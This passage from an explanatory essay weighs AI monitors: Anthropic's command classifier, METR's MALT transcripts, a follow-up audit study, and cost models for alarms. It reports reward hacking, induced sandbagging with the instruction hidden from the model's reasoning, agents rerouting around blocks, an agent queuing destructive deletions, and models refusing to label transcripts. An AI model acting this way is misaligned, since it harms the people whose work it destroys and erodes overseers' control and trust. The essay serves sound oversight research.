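Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want this result. Chance or a slight bias can't explain a gap of 75 percentage points, but the choice of commands could matter more. Anthropic designed the classifier to block destructive and irreversible actions, so a test made up of obvious examples would favor it. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the classifier in this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The low false alarm rate Anthropic measured on employees' ordinary work makes indiscriminate blocking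 an unlikely explanation, but that figure comes from an earlier version and different commands.

The testers weren't working on their own code, either. They had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database, while its owner would probably read more carefully and be more likely to recognise its name. But regular users have clicked through far more than 50 prompts. The true figure for people at work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The study is good evidence that prompting for every command is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't show how well people would respond to a monitor that interrupted them only a few times a week.

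### Reviewing an auditor's alarms

People who review agents' records after the event can take more time over each case, but they have many more cases to get through. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built *MALT* (2025), a set of labelled transcripts, to test monitors for this work. It includes 103 natural examples of reward hacking, which METR's staff found by checking odd scores, searching for keywords and reading transcripts. They found no natural examples of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly at a task), so they instructed a model to sabotage its work and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from the first model's reasoning.

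The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour when they flagged 5% of harmless runs. METR considered this useful for anyone with enough staff to review some false alarms, but not for anyone who could accept only very few.

A year later, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, using two of the models METR had used, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same 5% false alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson had kept METR's prompt for comparison and suspect that different wording would have prevented the refusals.

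GPT-5 caught 98% of reward hacking, according to OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news summary of the study, so newer models can't be the whole explanation for the better result on reward hacking. OpenTools reports 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, which is still a heavy workload for reviewers. At a 5% false alarm rate, that ratio would mean 3% to 4% of the runs were harmful. At 15 minutes per alarm, a reviewer would spend 750 hours on the 3,000 false ones. If harmful runs were ten times rarer, finding the same 2,000 would mean reading about 30,000 false alarms, roughly four years' work for one person.

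Security teams already deal with worse ratios. Intezer's *When the whole company adopts AI* (2026) classifies the security alerts that AI agents trigger at Intezer's customers as 94.1% noise, 5.8% genuine risks and 0.02% real attacks. These are a security vendor's own figures. The false alarm rate depends heavily on which alerts a team counts as useful. About one in 17 is useful if risky settings count, but one in 5,000 if the team is looking only for attacks.

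Hall and Thompson think current auditors are unsuitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. An estimate doesn't require anybody to sort the real alarms from the false ones. If the auditor flags a share *s* of all runs, and its miss rate *m* and false alarm rate *f* are known, the base rate is

*b* = (*s* − *f*) / (1 − *m* − *f*).

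If an auditor misses 20% of harmful runs, falsely flags 5% of harmless ones, and flags 7% of all runs, the estimated base rate of harmful runs is 2.7%. When harm is rare, this estimate is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If that rate were really 6%, the estimate would fall by half, to about 1.4%.

Review also costs money when AI does most of the reading. Hall and Thompson describe METR's investigation of a hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. The agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million file fragments from a message board. METR's team spent about $400,000 on AI models to analyse this material. The team also warned that one of those models, GPT-5.6 Sol, often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about.

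### What each response costs

A monitor can afford more false alarms if the response to each one is cheap. Let *H* be the cost of the harm that a correct alarm could prevent, *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm, and *r* the share of correct alarms for which the response actually prevents the harm. Ignoring the small cost of responding to correct alarms, the monitor is worth having if

*f* < *r*(1 − *m*)*bH* / [(1 − *b*)*C*].

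Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, the monitor misses 20% of those, each harmful action would take 10 hours to repair, and the response always works. With some invented but plausible costs, the limits are:

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Highest worthwhile false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries another route | 10 seconds | 29% |
| The agent pauses until the user answers | 2 minutes | 2.4% |
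| A specialist reviews the record | 20 minutes | 0.24% |
| The operator shuts the job down and restarts it | 4 hours | 0.02% |

A retry uses few resources, partly because it doesn't take up anyone's attention. Auto mode handles most of its blocks this way. But a retry prevents harm only if the agent's next attempt is safer, and *r* is smaller when the agent reaches the same harmful result by another route.

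The highest false alarm rate at which pausing the agent is still worthwhile depends on how often the user refuses harmful actions. If users refused only 13.6% of the harmful actions put to them, as the testers did, that rate would fall from 2.4% to 0.3%. More false alarms would probably make users even less attentive, which would lower the limit further. Timing also matters, because a question that takes two minutes to answer in the afternoon may hold up the agent's work all night if it comes at midnight.

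With specialist review, a team can run out of time long before the reviews stop being worthwhile. Five people who each spend six hours a day on alarms, at 20 minutes an alarm, can handle 90 a day. If the company's agents take a million actions a day, the false alarm rate has to stay below 0.01%, well under the table's limit of 0.24%. Above 0.01%, the team has to leave some alarms unread or read them faster.

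Shutting a job down makes sense mainly when the possible harm is very large. Anthropic describes an agent that tried to kill processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of AI chips. If the harm were equivalent to losing 10,000 hours of work instead of 10, even a four-hour shutdown would be worthwhile at a false alarm rate of up to 20%.

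A monitor that produces a score can trigger a retry at a low threshold and call a person only at a high one, so a larger share of the alarms people see are real. Telling people how confident the monitor is might also help, though the laboratory evidence for this is thin. Schuler describes a 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues in which six students worked through roughly 8,000 trials. Alarms with four levels of confidence worked better than yes-or-no alarms only when the students' other task was difficult. In Schuler's own experiments, people who knew how often the alarms were right adjusted to them slightly faster than people who had to find out for themselves.
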